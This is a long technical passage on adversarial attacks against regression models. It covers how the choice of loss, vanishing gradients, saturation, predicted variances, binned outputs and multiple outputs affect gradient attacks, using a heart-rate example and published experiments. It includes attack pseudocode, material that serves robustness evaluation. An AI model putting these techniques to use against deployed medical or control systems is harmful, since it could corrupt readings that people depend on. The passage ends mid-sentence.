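An attack on the squared error follows the sign of the residual, so if the prediction starts too high, the attack raises it further. This is always the better direction in a linear model, but it may not be in a nonlinear one. Suppose the heart-rate model predicts 72 bpm when the true rate is 70, and that it is linear except that it can't output more than 73. With an L∞ budget of 1, an attack could lower the prediction by 7 bpm to 65, for an error of 5. The squared-error attack instead raises it to 73, for an error of 3.

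The attacker can avoid this by dropping the loss and working with the model's output directly. The largest error must occur either where the output is highest or where it is lowest:

max |f(x′) − c| = the larger of (max f(x′) − c) and (c − min f(x′))

This turns one problem into two directional attacks, one that maximises f and another that maximises −f. The attacker runs both and keeps the worse result. For an L∞ budget, the procedure looks like this:

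```
input: model f, input x, reference value c,
       budget ε, step size α, number of steps K, number of starts S

worst_input ← x
worst_error ← |f(x) − c|

for d in (+1, −1):                    # +1 maximises f, −1 maximises −f
    for s = 1 to S:
        x′ ← x + random perturbation within ε
        for k = 1 to K:
            gradient ← derivatives of f at x′
            x′ ← x′ + α · d · sign(gradient)
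            x′ ← clip each feature to within ε of x
            x′ ← clip each feature to its valid range
            error ← |f(x′) − c|
            if error > worst_error:
                worst_error ← error
                worst_input ← x′

return worst_input, worst_error
```

This becomes a two-way FGSM if it takes one step of size ε from the unaltered input, and a two-way iterated FGSM if it takes several steps without a random perturbation at the start. For an L2 budget, each step uses the gradient divided by its L2 norm, and clipping scales the perturbation down to length ε if it is longer than that.

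The procedure uses the reference value only to compare errors, not to compute the gradient. It can therefore start from a residual of zero, and one pair of runs can be reused for several references if the attacker keeps the highest and lowest outputs. For the linear heart-rate model with a budget of 0.5, the attacker would choose 75.5 if the reference is 70 and 68.5 if it is 73. The procedure needs twice as many gradient computations, but an attacker who wants only a higher reading, or only a lower one, can skip half of them.

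According to *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Kong and Ge adapted iterated FGSM to regression by maximising the change in the output and scaling each gradient step. Of the 61 attacks in that review, 58 target classifiers.

### When the choice of loss does matter

The choice of loss matters when the size of ℓ′(r) affects the step. The simplest case is an attack that adds the raw gradient, without taking signs or dividing by its length. With a step size of 0.01 and a residual of 2, one raw step on the absolute error raises the heart-rate prediction by 0.21 bpm, while one on the squared error raises it by 0.84 bpm. The squared-error steps also get longer as the residual grows, since the slope is 2r. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) points out that taking signs discards information about the gradient's magnitude, but that attackers still prefer signs for L∞ budgets.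 Raw gradients are more common under L2.

Zhang and colleagues used raw gradients in UniAda, their attack on driving models. Their loss for a single output is

(1/β) · exp(−d · (f(x + δ) − f(x)) / β)

where d is +1 or −1 for the desired direction and β, which they set to 2, controls the sharpness. The attack minimises this loss. Unlike the squared error, it has a slope even when the prediction hasn't moved yet, but the slope shrinks as the attack succeeds. If someone used it on the heart-rate model, the slope would fall to about a sixth of its starting value once the prediction had moved by 3.5 bpm. Zhang and colleagues found that very small gradients made the search sluggish, so they stretched any nonzero gradient shorter than 0.3 to that length.

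The choice of loss also matters in UniAda, which looks for one perturbation that works on every frame of a video. The attack adds up the frames' gradients, each scaled by its own multiplier ℓ′(r), and taking the sign of the total doesn't remove these multipliers. The absolute error gives every frame the same multiplier, while the squared error gives larger multipliers to frames whose predictions have already moved furthest. The exponential loss gives larger multipliers to those that have moved least, which suits an attacker who wants to affect as many frames as possible.

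Optimisers that combine gradients from different steps have a similar problem. Momentum, for example, keeps a running total of past gradients and steps in its direction. Suppose the output's derivative with respect to a feature is +3 at the first step and −2 at the second, while the residual grows from 2 to 4. With the absolute error, the total is 3 − 2 = +1, so the attack raises the feature. The squared error multiplies each derivative by twice the residual, which makes the total 4 × 3 − 8 × 2 = −4, so the attack lowers it.

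Dong and colleagues had a remedy for this in their momentum version of iterated FGSM:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓ J / ‖∇ₓ J‖₁,  xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Here g is the running total and μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. They divided each gradient by its L1 norm because they noticed that the scale varied from step to step. For a regression model with one output, this division also removes the size of ℓ′(r), so the losses become equivalent again. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) lists this attack and a Nesterov momentum variant as extensions of iterated FGSM.

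The loss also matters if the attacker has no fixed budget and instead adds a penalty on the size of the perturbation. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* does this by minimising

‖δ‖₂ − k · (f(x + δ) − y)²

where k sets how much a larger error is worth compared with a smaller perturbation. The steepness of the loss now helps decide whether making the perturbation longer is worth the penalty. In a linear model, each extra unit of L2 length can add ‖w‖₂ to the size of the residual. With the absolute error, an attack is worthwhile only if k exceeds 1/‖w‖₂, which is about 0.22 for the heart-rate model. With the squared error, the first small step from a residual of 2 already pays off if k exceeds about 0.05, and every further step pays off more. Nothing in either objective tells a worthwhile attack on a linear model to stop, so it continues until it reaches the edge of the valid input range. In the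 steering experiments, binary search led to a k of 100 as the most acceptable compromise.

### Moving the output by a set amount

An attacker who wants to raise the output by at least t can build a stopping point into the objective. Meng and colleagues did this in two attacks on their models of drowsiness and reaction time. Both attacks use a hinge loss:

h(x′) = max{ f(x) + t − f(x′), 0 }

This is how far the prediction still has to rise. The loss is zero when the prediction is at or above f(x) + t.

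Their formal goal is to find the smallest perturbation that satisfies f(x′) ≥ y + t, where y is the true value, but the hinge loss and the success rate both use the clean prediction f(x) in place of y. For the heart-rate model with t = 3, the formal goal would be 73 bpm, only 1 bpm above the clean prediction, whereas the hinge loss requires 75. The difference also mattered in their experiments, where t was 0.2. Before any attack, their models had a root mean square error between 0.13 and 0.24, so many clean predictions must have been wrong by a large fraction of t.

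Their iterated attack, IFGSM-R, takes signed steps to reduce the hinge loss:

xₘ₊₁ = Clip{ xₘ − α · sign(∇ₓ h(xₘ)) }

While the prediction is below the goal, the slope of the hinge with respect to the output is −1, so the two minus signs cancel and each step moves the input by α · sign(∇ₓ f). IFGSM-R is therefore an upward directional attack that stops when the prediction reaches the goal. For the heart-rate model with t = 3, an L∞ budget of 0.5 and steps of 0.1, each step adds 0.7 bpm. The prediction rises from 72 to 72.7, 73.4, 74.1, 74.8 and 75.5, where the hinge loss is zero.

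Their other attack, CW-R, adapts the method that Carlini and Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It has no fixed budget and minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂ + k · h(x′)

To keep every input value between 0 and 1, CW-R writes x′ as ½(tanh(ω) + 1) and searches over ω, which can take any value. It also needs a suitable k. The attack fails if k is too small, because shortening the perturbation then counts for more than reaching the goal, while a k that is too large leaves the perturbation's length with little effect on the search. Meng and colleagues started with k = 0.01 and ran nine rounds of binary search between 0 and 10,000. The search lowers k after a success and raises it after a failure, and the attack returns the shortest successful perturbation it has found.

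In a linear model, the ideal solution reaches the goal exactly for any k above 1/‖w‖₂, because the hinge's slope stays constant until the goal is met. If the attacker squared the hinge, its slope would shrink to zero near the goal, and the ideal solution would always fall short by 1/(2k‖w‖₂). For the heart-rate model with k = 1, the shortfall would be about 0.11 bpm, and a larger k would reduce it without eliminating it.

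The two attacks also spread their changes differently. To raise the heart-rate prediction by 3 bpm, IFGSM-R ends with the perturbation (0.5, −0.5, 0.5), with an L2 length of 0.87. The ideal CW-R solution is about (0.57, −0.29, 0.14), with a length of 0.65. It is shorter because it puts most of the change where the model is most sensitive, but its change to the first feature exceeds the 0.5 limit set for IFGSM-R.

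### Results on drowsiness and reaction time

Meng and colleagues tested both attacks on two datasets. Models estimated drivers' drowsiness in the first, which had 15 usable subjects, and how quickly people would respond to a visual signal in the second, which had 17. On each dataset, the researchers attacked a ridge regression, which is a linear model with a penalty on large weights, and a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units. They trained some models on a random part of one person's data and tested them on the rest, and trained others only on other people's data. IFGSM-R took 25 steps of 0.001, with budgets from 0.001 to 0.03.

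With t = 0.2, the success rates of both attacks were between 98.97% and 100%. The results for the neural networks show where the attacks differed:

| Data and training | Success, CW-R / IFGSM-R | Average rise, CW-R / IFGSM-R | L2 distortion, CW-R / IFGSM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness, same person | 99.94% / 99.54% | 0.200 / 0.245 | 0.59 / 1.73 |
| Drowsiness, other people | 100% / 99.97% | 0.200 / 0.260 | 0.40 / 1.34 |
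| Reaction time, same person | 100% / 99.19% | 0.200 / 0.220 | 3.70 / 7.84 |
| Reaction time, other people | 99.91% / 99.56% | 0.200 / 0.255 | 0.53 / 2.31 |

CW-R raised the average prediction by almost exactly the required 0.2, while IFGSM-R raised it by more than that. IFGSM-R's perturbations were also about two to four times as long, partly because CW-R minimises L2 length and IFGSM-R doesn't. Meng and colleagues concluded that CW-R was generally more effective but needed much more computation, as it repeats a whole optimisation for each value of k. They also wrote that CW-R's success rate was always slightly higher, but in their figures for the ridge regression that predicted reaction times from other people's data, CW-R succeeded 99.81% of the time and IFGSM-R 99.94%.

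The attacks always pushed predictions upwards, so some successful attacks may have brought a low prediction closer to the truth. Overall, though, the models became less accurate. For the neural network that estimated drowsiness in the same person, CW-R increased the root mean square error from 0.136 to 0.237.

As a control, Meng and colleagues added random Gaussian noise with about the same L2 size as the largest distortions from their attacks. Its success rate was 0.00% in every setting, and the average predictions were unchanged to four decimal places. Random changes to many inputs mostly cancel out, but Gaussian noise was also a weak test because it spreads its energy over all frequencies, and the models used only the strength of the signal between 4 and 13 Hz. The deliberate perturbations against the reaction-time network had most of their energy between 3 and 10 Hz. Random noise confined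 to the same band would have been a fairer comparison, because it would have separated the benefit of knowing the gradient from the benefit of choosing the right frequencies.

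## When do the gradients of the attack objective vanish or mislead?

A gradient attack can miss a harmful perturbation that lies well within its budget. The gradient can be zero where the attack starts, or it can point in the less harmful of two directions. The attack can also increase its objective without making the prediction worse. If these failures go unnoticed, the model looks more robust than it is.

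Most of these failures follow from the algebra of the objective. It is less clear how often they spoil real attacks, because few researchers have measured both a failure and its remedy in the same study. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* found that the field still lacks theory and evaluation strategies for regression attacks.

### A zero gradient at the clean prediction

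If an attack measures deviation from the clean prediction, the squared-error objective is (f(x′) − f(x))², and its gradient is

2 · (f(x′) − f(x)) · ∇ₓ f(x′)

At the unaltered input, the first bracket is zero, so the gradient is zero however sensitive the model is. For the heart-rate model, the gradient is 2 × (72 − 72) × (4, −2, 1) = (0, 0, 0). FGSM takes the signs of these zeros and returns the input unchanged. Iterated FGSM, or PGD without a random start, gets the same zero gradient at every step and never moves. An L2 attack that divides the gradient by its length must compute 0/0, which is undefined. The attacker records a change of 0 bpm, even though an L∞ budget of 0.5 allows a change of 3.5 bpm.

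The Huber and log-cosh losses are also flat at zero, so they fail in the same way. Absolute error has a kink at zero, but common software such as PyTorch sets the slope there to zero. The objective that Machiraju and Balasubramanian minimise, a required deviation minus the actual one, has the same kink. The kink is a problem only if the attack starts from the unaltered image.

Any smooth measure of change from the clean output has zero gradient at the clean input, because the change is smallest there. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), which introduced a way of training models to give similar outputs for similar inputs, encountered this problem with a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) encountered it with software agents that choose continuous actions, such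 as the forces in a robot's joints. Its two remedies are to add random noise to the gradient steps and to replace the network with a simpler function that is always at least as large as the objective.

The usual remedy is a random start. If an attack on the heart-rate model starts at (0.1, 0, 0), the prediction is 72.4, the residual is 0.4, and the gradient is 0.8 × (4, −2, 1), which has the right signs. The start can be very small, as long as rounding doesn't erase its effect on the prediction. Near 72, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.000008 apart, so a start that changes the prediction by much less leaves the residual at zero.

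However, a random start leaves the direction of the attack to chance. Half of all starts raise the heart-rate prediction slightly and half lower it, and the attack then continues in the same direction. In a linear model, both directions produce equally large changes. But in the earlier example, where the model can't output more than 73 bpm and the L∞ budget is 1, raising the prediction changes it by only 1 bpm, while lowering it changes it by 7. An attacker who uses one random start has a 50% chance of missing the larger change. Using five starts reduces that chance to about 3%.

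*Virtual Adversarial Training* uses its random start more economically. Since the slope is zero, it looks at the curvature, which a matrix H of second derivatives describes. Multiplying a random direction d by H, again and again, turns it towards the direction in which the output changes fastest. This is called power iteration, and a single round was enough for good results on several benchmarks. For squared error with one output, the algebra explains why one round can suffice. At the clean input, H = 2∇f∇fᵀ, so

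Hd = 2 · (∇f · d) · ∇f

The result always lies along the input gradient. In the heart-rate model, d = (1, 0, 0) gives (32, −16, 8). The method fails only if d is perpendicular to the gradient, as with d = (1, 2, 0). This almost never happens when d is chosen at random.

Power iteration doesn't determine the sign of the perturbation either. Balda and colleagues assumed that the clean prediction is close to the true value, which removes the linear term from their approximation of the squared error. The remaining quadratic term is the same for a perturbation and its opposite, so their solutions come in pairs, +η and −η. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) evaluates both and keeps the one that changes the output more.

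If the model has a single output, the attacker doesn't need any of this, because differentiating f itself gives the gradient (4, −2, 1). Using the true value as the reference usually works too. Nguyen and Raff started their ten-step attack at the unaltered input, but they measured error from the true value, so the residual was rarely zero. If a model fits its training data exactly, however, the residual is zero on every training example, and FGSM can't produce adversarial examples from them.

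### A residual with the wrong sign

The gradient can mislead the attack even when the residual is nonzero. If the true rate is 70 and the capped model predicts 72, an attack on the squared error raises the prediction to 73, although lowering it to 65 would cause a larger error. An attack that only takes steps that increase the error won't reach 65, because the error first shrinks to zero as the prediction falls from 72 to 70.

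A random start can lead the attack to the larger error, but only by chance. If each feature starts at a random value within the budget, about one start in four gives a prediction below 70, and the attack then lowers it to 65. With ten starts, the chance of missing the larger error is still about 5%. Running one attack to raise the prediction and another to lower it removes this dependence on chance, although either can still get stuck at a local optimum in a more complicated model.

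### A two-way choice for control agents

*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) comes closest to measuring these problems. It attacks agents that decide when to charge and discharge a battery in a simulated building. Each agent observes 31 features, such as the temperature, solar generation and electricity price. If an agent chooses its charging rate from a continuous range, the network that makes the choice is a regression model.

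The paper's first untargeted attacks were on an agent that chose among 20 fixed levels of charging and discharging. They changed about 99% of its actions but did little harm, raising the building's electricity consumption from 0.88 to between 0.91 and 0.93 times its level without the agent. An attack that steered the agent to the worst possible action at each moment raised consumption to 3.27 times that level, but it needed perturbations about ten times as large, including changes of several degrees to the temperature readings.

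Broda-Milian and colleagues wanted to do more damage without such obvious changes, so they recast the output as a choice between charging and discharging. For the agent with fixed levels, they kept only the highest charging score and the highest discharging score. For a continuous output y, whose sign distinguishes charging from discharging, they replaced y with the pair (y, −y) and treated the larger number as the chosen class. The added layer, which they call a bifurcation layer, lets attacks designed for classifiers run on a regression model.

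This should help because the difference between the two scores is 2y, and its gradient, 2∇f, doesn't vanish at the clean prediction. The attack lowers a positive output and raises a negative one, so it is in effect a directional attack whose direction depends on the agent's original decision.

They compared PGD with and without the added layer, using 100 steps and an L∞ budget of 0.05:

| Agent and attack | Decisions reversed | Electricity consumption | Daily peaks | Ramping (changes in demand) |
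|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous agent, direct | 27% | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Continuous agent, two-way | 95.7% | 1.24 | 1.93 | 2.06 |
| Fixed-level agent, direct | 4.2% | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.16 |
| Fixed-level agent, two-way | 26.1% | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.52 |

For the continuous agent, the direct attack could use squared, absolute or Huber loss. Broda-Milian and colleagues don't report results for the three separately, but this probably matters little because their PGD takes signed steps, and with one output, all three losses give gradients with the same signs.

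In the published pseudocode, the direct attack starts with a perturbation of zero and uses the network's own prediction as the reference. Followed literally, the attack should never change the perturbation. Since it reversed 27% of the decisions, either the code differed from the pseudocode or the reference differed slightly from the network's output. If chance then determined the direction, about half the attacks would have pushed a charging agent to charge even more. The two-way attack was clearly stronger, but the experiment can't separate the benefit of a working start from that of a better direction. Running the direct attack both ways would have helped separate them.

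The trick also depends on zero being a meaningful threshold. A heart-rate prediction is always positive, so a pair such as (72, −72) would always lead the attacker to lower the reading. Subtracting a meaningful threshold first would fix this. With a threshold of 100 bpm, the pair becomes (−28, 28), and the attack pushes a normal reading up towards and past 100.

The early attacks on the battery agent also show that an attack can change an output without doing harm. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* supports this with two attacks on simulated walking robots. The first searches for the perturbation that changes the robot's action most. The second learns to estimate how much reward will follow each action, then searches for the perturbation that leads to the action with the lowest estimate. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, the average reward was 3,168 without an attack, 1,505 under the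 first attack and 779 under the second. For a two-legged robot called Walker2d, the first attack reduced the reward only from 4,620 to 4,469, about as much as random noise did, but the second reduced it to 914.

### Overshooting a target

A targeted attacker has a different problem, because a signed step has the same length however close the prediction is to the target. Suppose the attacker wants the heart-rate model to predict 74 bpm and minimises the squared distance to 74 in signed steps of 0.1. Each step changes the prediction by 0.7 bpm, so it goes from 72 to 72.7, 73.4 and 74.1. The residual has now changed sign, so the next step takes the prediction back to 73.4, and it then alternates between these last two values. The attack ends 0.6 bpm from the target if it stops after ten steps, but 0.1 bpm away if it stops after eleven.

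The easiest remedy is to keep the best input found instead of the last one. Shrinking the steps also helps. Broda-Milian and colleagues halved their step size after every 25 steps, so the last 25 steps were an eighth the size of the first 25. In the heart-rate example, that would reduce the swing from 0.7 bpm to about 0.09 bpm.

The attacker could also use the raw gradient, which shrinks as the prediction approaches the target. With step size α, each step on the squared error multiplies the heart-rate residual by 1 − 42α, where 42 is twice the squared length of the input gradient. A step size of about 0.024 reaches the target in one step, and smaller step sizes approach it gradually. Above about 0.048, each step moves the prediction further from the target until clipping limits the change.

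FGSM can overshoot by much more, because it always uses the whole budget. With a budget of 0.5, it moves the heart-rate prediction from 72 to 75.5 bpm. If the target is 73, the prediction goes from 1 bpm away to 2.5 bpm away. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* compared a one-step attack of this kind with an iterated one that uses raw gradients. In a simple linear test, the two did about equally well until the budget was large enough to reach the target. Against a small neural network for rating wine, the one-step attack needed a larger budget and was less stable.

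An attacker who only wants to raise the prediction by at least 2 bpm can avoid the back-and-forth by using a hinge loss, which stops the attack at 74.1 bpm. The prediction then overshoots the target by less than one step. Such overshoot could explain why the iterated attack by Meng and colleagues raised average predictions by more than they intended.

A two-sided version, max{|f(x′) − z| − τ, 0}, can stop near an exact target z, where τ is the largest acceptable miss. With steps of 0.7 bpm, τ must be at least 0.35 bpm, or the prediction may jump over the acceptable range. These attacks are unsuitable for finding the worst case because the gradient is zero once the prediction reaches the goal, even if the prediction could be pushed further.

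### Saturated, clipped and rounded outputs

Sometimes the model's last step removes the gradient, whichever objective the attacker chooses. Many networks use a sigmoid function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), to keep their output within a range. Suppose a heart-rate network computes a number u and reports 40 + 160σ(u), which always lies between 40 and 200 bpm. The slope of the output with respect to u is

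160 · σ(u) · (1 − σ(u))

When the network outputs 72 bpm, the slope is 25.6 bpm per unit of u. At u = 10, where the output is 199.99 bpm, the slope is about 0.007, so a raw gradient step would be roughly 3,500 times shorter. A signed step would still work there because it ignores the size of the gradient. But at u = 18, σ(u) rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the slope becomes zero and the signed step fails too.

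The remedy is to differentiate u instead of the final output. The sigmoid is an increasing function, so any change that raises u also raises the reported rate. Evidence that this helps comes from classifiers, which turn raw scores, called logits, into probabilities using a similar function called softmax. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) tested attacks on classifiers that randomly alter each image before classifying it. Attacks that used average logits were consistently stronger than those that used average probabilities.

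Clipping a model's output makes the gradient drop abruptly to exactly zero when the prediction leaves the allowed range. Suppose the heart-rate model would predict 205 bpm for some input, but the software caps the displayed value at 200. The gradient of the displayed value is then zero, so an attacker can't use it to lower the reading. With an L∞ budget of 1, an attack on the unclipped prediction could lower it by 7 bpm, and the display would then read 198.

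Rounding a model's output to whole numbers makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. For example, if an attacker with a perturbation budget of 0.05 can raise the prediction from 72 to 72.35, the rounded output stays at 72. With a budget of 0.1, the prediction reaches 72.7, which rounds to 73. The attacker can compute gradients as if there were no rounding, then measure success on the rounded output. Some other post-processing is harder to bypass, such as reading a heart rate from the tallest peak in a signal's spectrum.

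Random sampling also makes the gradient harder to compute. *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (2020) studied models that forecast a series by repeatedly drawing random values from a predicted distribution. It compared two ways of computing a gradient through the sampling. Reparametrisation writes each sample as μ + σz, where μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation and z is random noise that doesn't depend on the input, so ordinary differentiation works. The score-function method multiplies each outcome by the derivative of the logarithm of its probability. Both produced successful attacks, but reparametrisation was crucial for keeping the perturbations small.

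A simple case suggests why. Suppose μ is 72 bpm, σ is 5, and the attacker wants the derivative of the average sample with respect to μ, which is 1. Reparametrisation gives exactly 1 from every sample. The basic score-function estimate is also 1 on average, but its standard deviation is about 14.5 per sample, so reducing the standard error to 0.5 would take more than 800 samples. Subtracting 72 from every outcome first would reduce the standard deviation by a factor of about ten.

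### Saturation and rounding in classifiers

Classifiers have their own saturation problem when the attack uses the usual objective, cross-entropy loss. The gradient of this loss becomes tiny when the classifier is very confident in the correct class. In a two-class model, if the correct class's logit is 20 higher than the other's, the other class's probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic.

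*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares the largest possible error from such rounding with the size of the gradient, for targeted and untargeted attacks, before and after each succeeds. When the gradient is small, the error can be as large as the gradient, and the computed direction may be meaningless.

Their remedy is to divide the logits by the gap between the two highest and multiply them by a number t before computing the loss. An earlier version of the method fixed t at 1, while the new one recalculates it at every step to make the relevant part of the gradient as large as possible. With only two classes, the best t for an attack that hasn't yet succeeded solves t = 1 + e^(−t), which gives about 1.28. The gradient is then only about 4% larger than with t = 1, so the new version should do only slightly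 better than the old one.

Yu and colleagues measured roughly this effect by running PGD for 100 steps on 15 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Against the neural level sets defence, attacks with ordinary cross-entropy left accuracy at 79.12%. Rescaling with t = 1 reduced this to 40.15%, and the new version reduced it to 40.12%. For the other 14 defences, the new version lowered accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points more than ordinary cross-entropy did. The problem was therefore modest for most of these models, but it made neural level sets look about twice as strong as it was.

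Squared error doesn't involve exponentials, so a regression attack that uses it avoids this problem. Its slope grows as the prediction moves away from the reference value. But both losses are flattest when the prediction is close to the reference, which is where most attacks begin. Rescaling can make a tiny gradient usable, but it doesn't help when the residual is exactly zero, because the gradient is then zero too.

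A two-way attack on a regression model can have the same vanishing gradient as an attack on a classifier. If the two scores are 72 and −72, they differ by 144, and the cross-entropy gradient contains e^(−144), which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The difference between the scores still has a slope of 2 with respect to the prediction, so it is a safer objective here.

### Models that predict a mean and a variance

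Some regression models predict a distribution instead of a single number, usually by giving a mean μ and a variance σ². *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) gives the usual training loss, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. Leaving out a constant, it is

L = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

An attacker can raise this loss without changing the predicted mean. Suppose the heart-rate model predicts a mean of 72 bpm with a standard deviation of 1, and the true rate is 70. The loss is 2. If an attack moves the mean to 75.5 and leaves the standard deviation alone, the loss rises to 15.1. If it leaves the mean at 72 but cuts the standard deviation to 0.25, the loss rises to 30.6. The second attack produces about twice the loss of the first, even though the displayed heart rate hasn't changed.

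The derivatives show when this happens:

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y)/σ²,  ∂L/∂(log σ) = 1 − (y − μ)²/σ²

*Logistic-Normal Likelihoods for Heteroscedastic Label Noise* (2023) gives the first of these derivatives in a more general form that covers several outputs at once. The second, with respect to the standard deviation σ, is negative when the error is larger than σ, so the attack shrinks σ and makes the model overconfident. When the error is smaller than σ, the attack increases σ. If σ in the example were 4, doubling it would raise the loss from about 1.5 to 2.1. In practice, the attack combines both derivatives, weighting them by how strongly each feature affects the mean and σ.

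Using the clean mean as the reference makes the problem worse. The derivative with respect to μ is then zero, while the derivative with respect to log σ is 1, so at first the attack only increases the predicted uncertainty. This failure is harder to notice than an attack that doesn't move at all, because the loss still rises as expected.

The likelihood has long been a standard score for networks that predict a mean and a variance. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) trains ensembles of these networks, partly on adversarial examples, with each feature's perturbation budget set to 1% of its range in the training data. Perturbations that follow the gradient of the likelihood may change the predicted variance as well as the mean. An attacker who wants to change the displayed number should differentiate only the mean, μ.

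An attack can also aim to change the variance. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* defines one attack on the predicted mean and another on the whole predictive distribution. The mean attack minimises (μ(x′) − G)², where μ(x′) is the predicted mean and G is the target. The gradient of this objective is 2(μ(x′) − G)∇μ(x′). An attacker who has to estimate μ(x′) and ∇μ(x′) by sampling uses separate samples for each, because errors in the two estimates could otherwise be correlated and bias their product.

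The second attack is designed to match a target distribution, for instance one with twice the mean and four times the variance. It reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they match. On California house prices, a budget of 0.2 cut the average KL divergence from the target from 4.00 to 0.82, but a larger budget of 0.5 cut it only to 0.89. For the wine-rating network, the attack raised the predicted probability that one wine's quality score exceeded 7.5 from almost zero to more than 90%.

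Variance alone can be difficult to increase. The same study describes a linear model trained on 700 examples, where most of the predicted variance came from noise in the outcomes, which the attacker can't affect by changing the input. The study then used a newly generated dataset of only 10 examples to give the attack a better chance. On this dataset, the attack mostly moved inputs away from the training data, to regions where the model was less certain. But for one input near the middle of the data, an L2 budget of 1 was too small to reach the target of four times the original variance.

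Other researchers have tried to make models overconfident. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) includes a Minimum Variance Attack, which changes the input so that a model's repeated random predictions agree. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes earlier work by Galil and El-Yaniv, who changed a classifier's confidence but kept its labels the same so that users wouldn't notice. A similar attack on a heart-rate monitor would keep the reading at 72 but change its stated uncertainty. This wouldn't show up as an error in the predicted rate, but it could matter if the monitor hides readings with high uncertainty.

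### Models that predict bins

A model can also predict a continuous quantity by dividing its range into bins, assigning each bin a probability, and reporting the probability-weighted average of the bin values. Designers often train such models with cross-entropy, as they would a classifier. But cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct bin, while the reported value depends on the probabilities of all the bins.

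Suppose the bins are 60, 70, 80 and 120 bpm, and the true rate is 70:

| Prediction | P(60) | P(70) | P(80) | P(120) | Cross-entropy | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.51 | 72 |
| Attack A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.61 | 70 |
| Attack B | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 90 |

Attack A triples the cross-entropy but makes the reported rate exactly right. Attack B creates an error of 20 bpm without changing the cross-entropy at all. An attacker who wants to change the reported rate should therefore differentiate the weighted average. Its derivative with respect to a bin's logit is

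p · (c − m)

where p is the bin's probability, c is its value and m is the current average. In the clean prediction, the derivative for the 80 bpm bin is 0.3 × (80 − 72) = 2.4. If the 120 bpm bin had a probability of 0.001 instead of zero, its derivative would be only about 0.05, even though shifting probability there could do far more damage. The attacker can deal with this by running separate attacks that raise the logits of distant bins.

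If the model reports the most probable bin instead of the average, it has decision boundaries like a classifier, and cross-entropy can still mislead. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example of a linear classifier with two features and three classes. With an L2 budget of 0.8, the perturbation that maximises cross-entropy leaves the input in its correct class. Another perturbation of the same size does change the class, and maximising the margin (a wrong class's score minus the correct one's) finds it. For a binned heart-rate model, the attacker could run this margin attack once for each wrong bin and keep the perturbation that moves the prediction furthest from the true rate.

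## What should the attack maximise when the model has many outputs?

When a model has one output, most losses lead to the same attack, because each can only rescale the input gradient or reverse its direction. A model with several outputs has a separate input gradient for each. An attacker usually can't push every output as far as possible at once, so they have to decide how much each one counts, which they do by choosing the loss.

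Suppose the heart-rate model also predicts a breathing rate. It predicts 72 beats and 16 breaths per minute for a patient whose true rates are 70 and 15, so the residuals are 2 and 1. Each row of the Jacobian J is the input gradient of one output:

```
J = |  4  −2   1 |   heart rate
    |  1  −2  −3 |   breathing rate
```

The gradient of any loss is a weighted sum of these rows. The weights are the slopes of the loss with respect to the two residuals, r₁ and r₂:

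∇ₓ ℓ = (∂ℓ/∂r₁) · (4, −2, 1) + (∂ℓ/∂r₂) · (1, −2, −3)

The table shows what FGSM does with three losses and an L∞ budget of 0.5:

| Loss | Weights on the two rows | Gradient | Change in heart rate | Change in breathing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors | 4 and 2 | (18, −12, −2) | +2.5 | +3.0 |
| Sum of absolute errors | 1 and 1 | (5, −4, −2) | +2.5 | +3.0 |
| Largest error | 1 and 0 | (4, −2, 1) | +3.5 | 0 |

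The losses lead to different changes in the third feature, which raises one output and lowers the other. The largest-error loss leaves out the breathing error, so maximising it raises the third feature. Squared error weights each row by its residual, so the direction of the change depends on how wrong the model already is. If the heart-rate residual were 4 instead of 2, maximising squared error would raise the third feature too.

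The units of the outputs also affect the weights. If the model reported heart rate in beats per second, the first row would shrink by a factor of 60, and an attack on the squared error would target breathing almost entirely. Dividing each output by its normal spread avoids this, but that is also a decision about how much each output matters.

### The largest output change as a matrix norm

Gupta and colleagues built their attack around the Jacobian. They look for the perturbation that maximises

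‖f(x + δ) − y‖_q  subject to  ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

Here p is the norm that limits the input change and q is the norm that measures the output error.

This problem is hard because f is nonlinear, but two approximations simplify it. The first replaces f(x + δ) with f(x) + Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of f at x. The second assumes that the clean prediction f(x) is close to the true value y. The attacker then only has to maximise ‖Jδ‖_q subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε. The maximum is ε times the operator norm of J, which is the largest possible ratio of ‖Jδ‖_q to ‖δ‖_p.

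Gupta and colleagues list six pairs of norms for which the best perturbation has an explicit form. For the two-output model and a budget of 0.5, they give:

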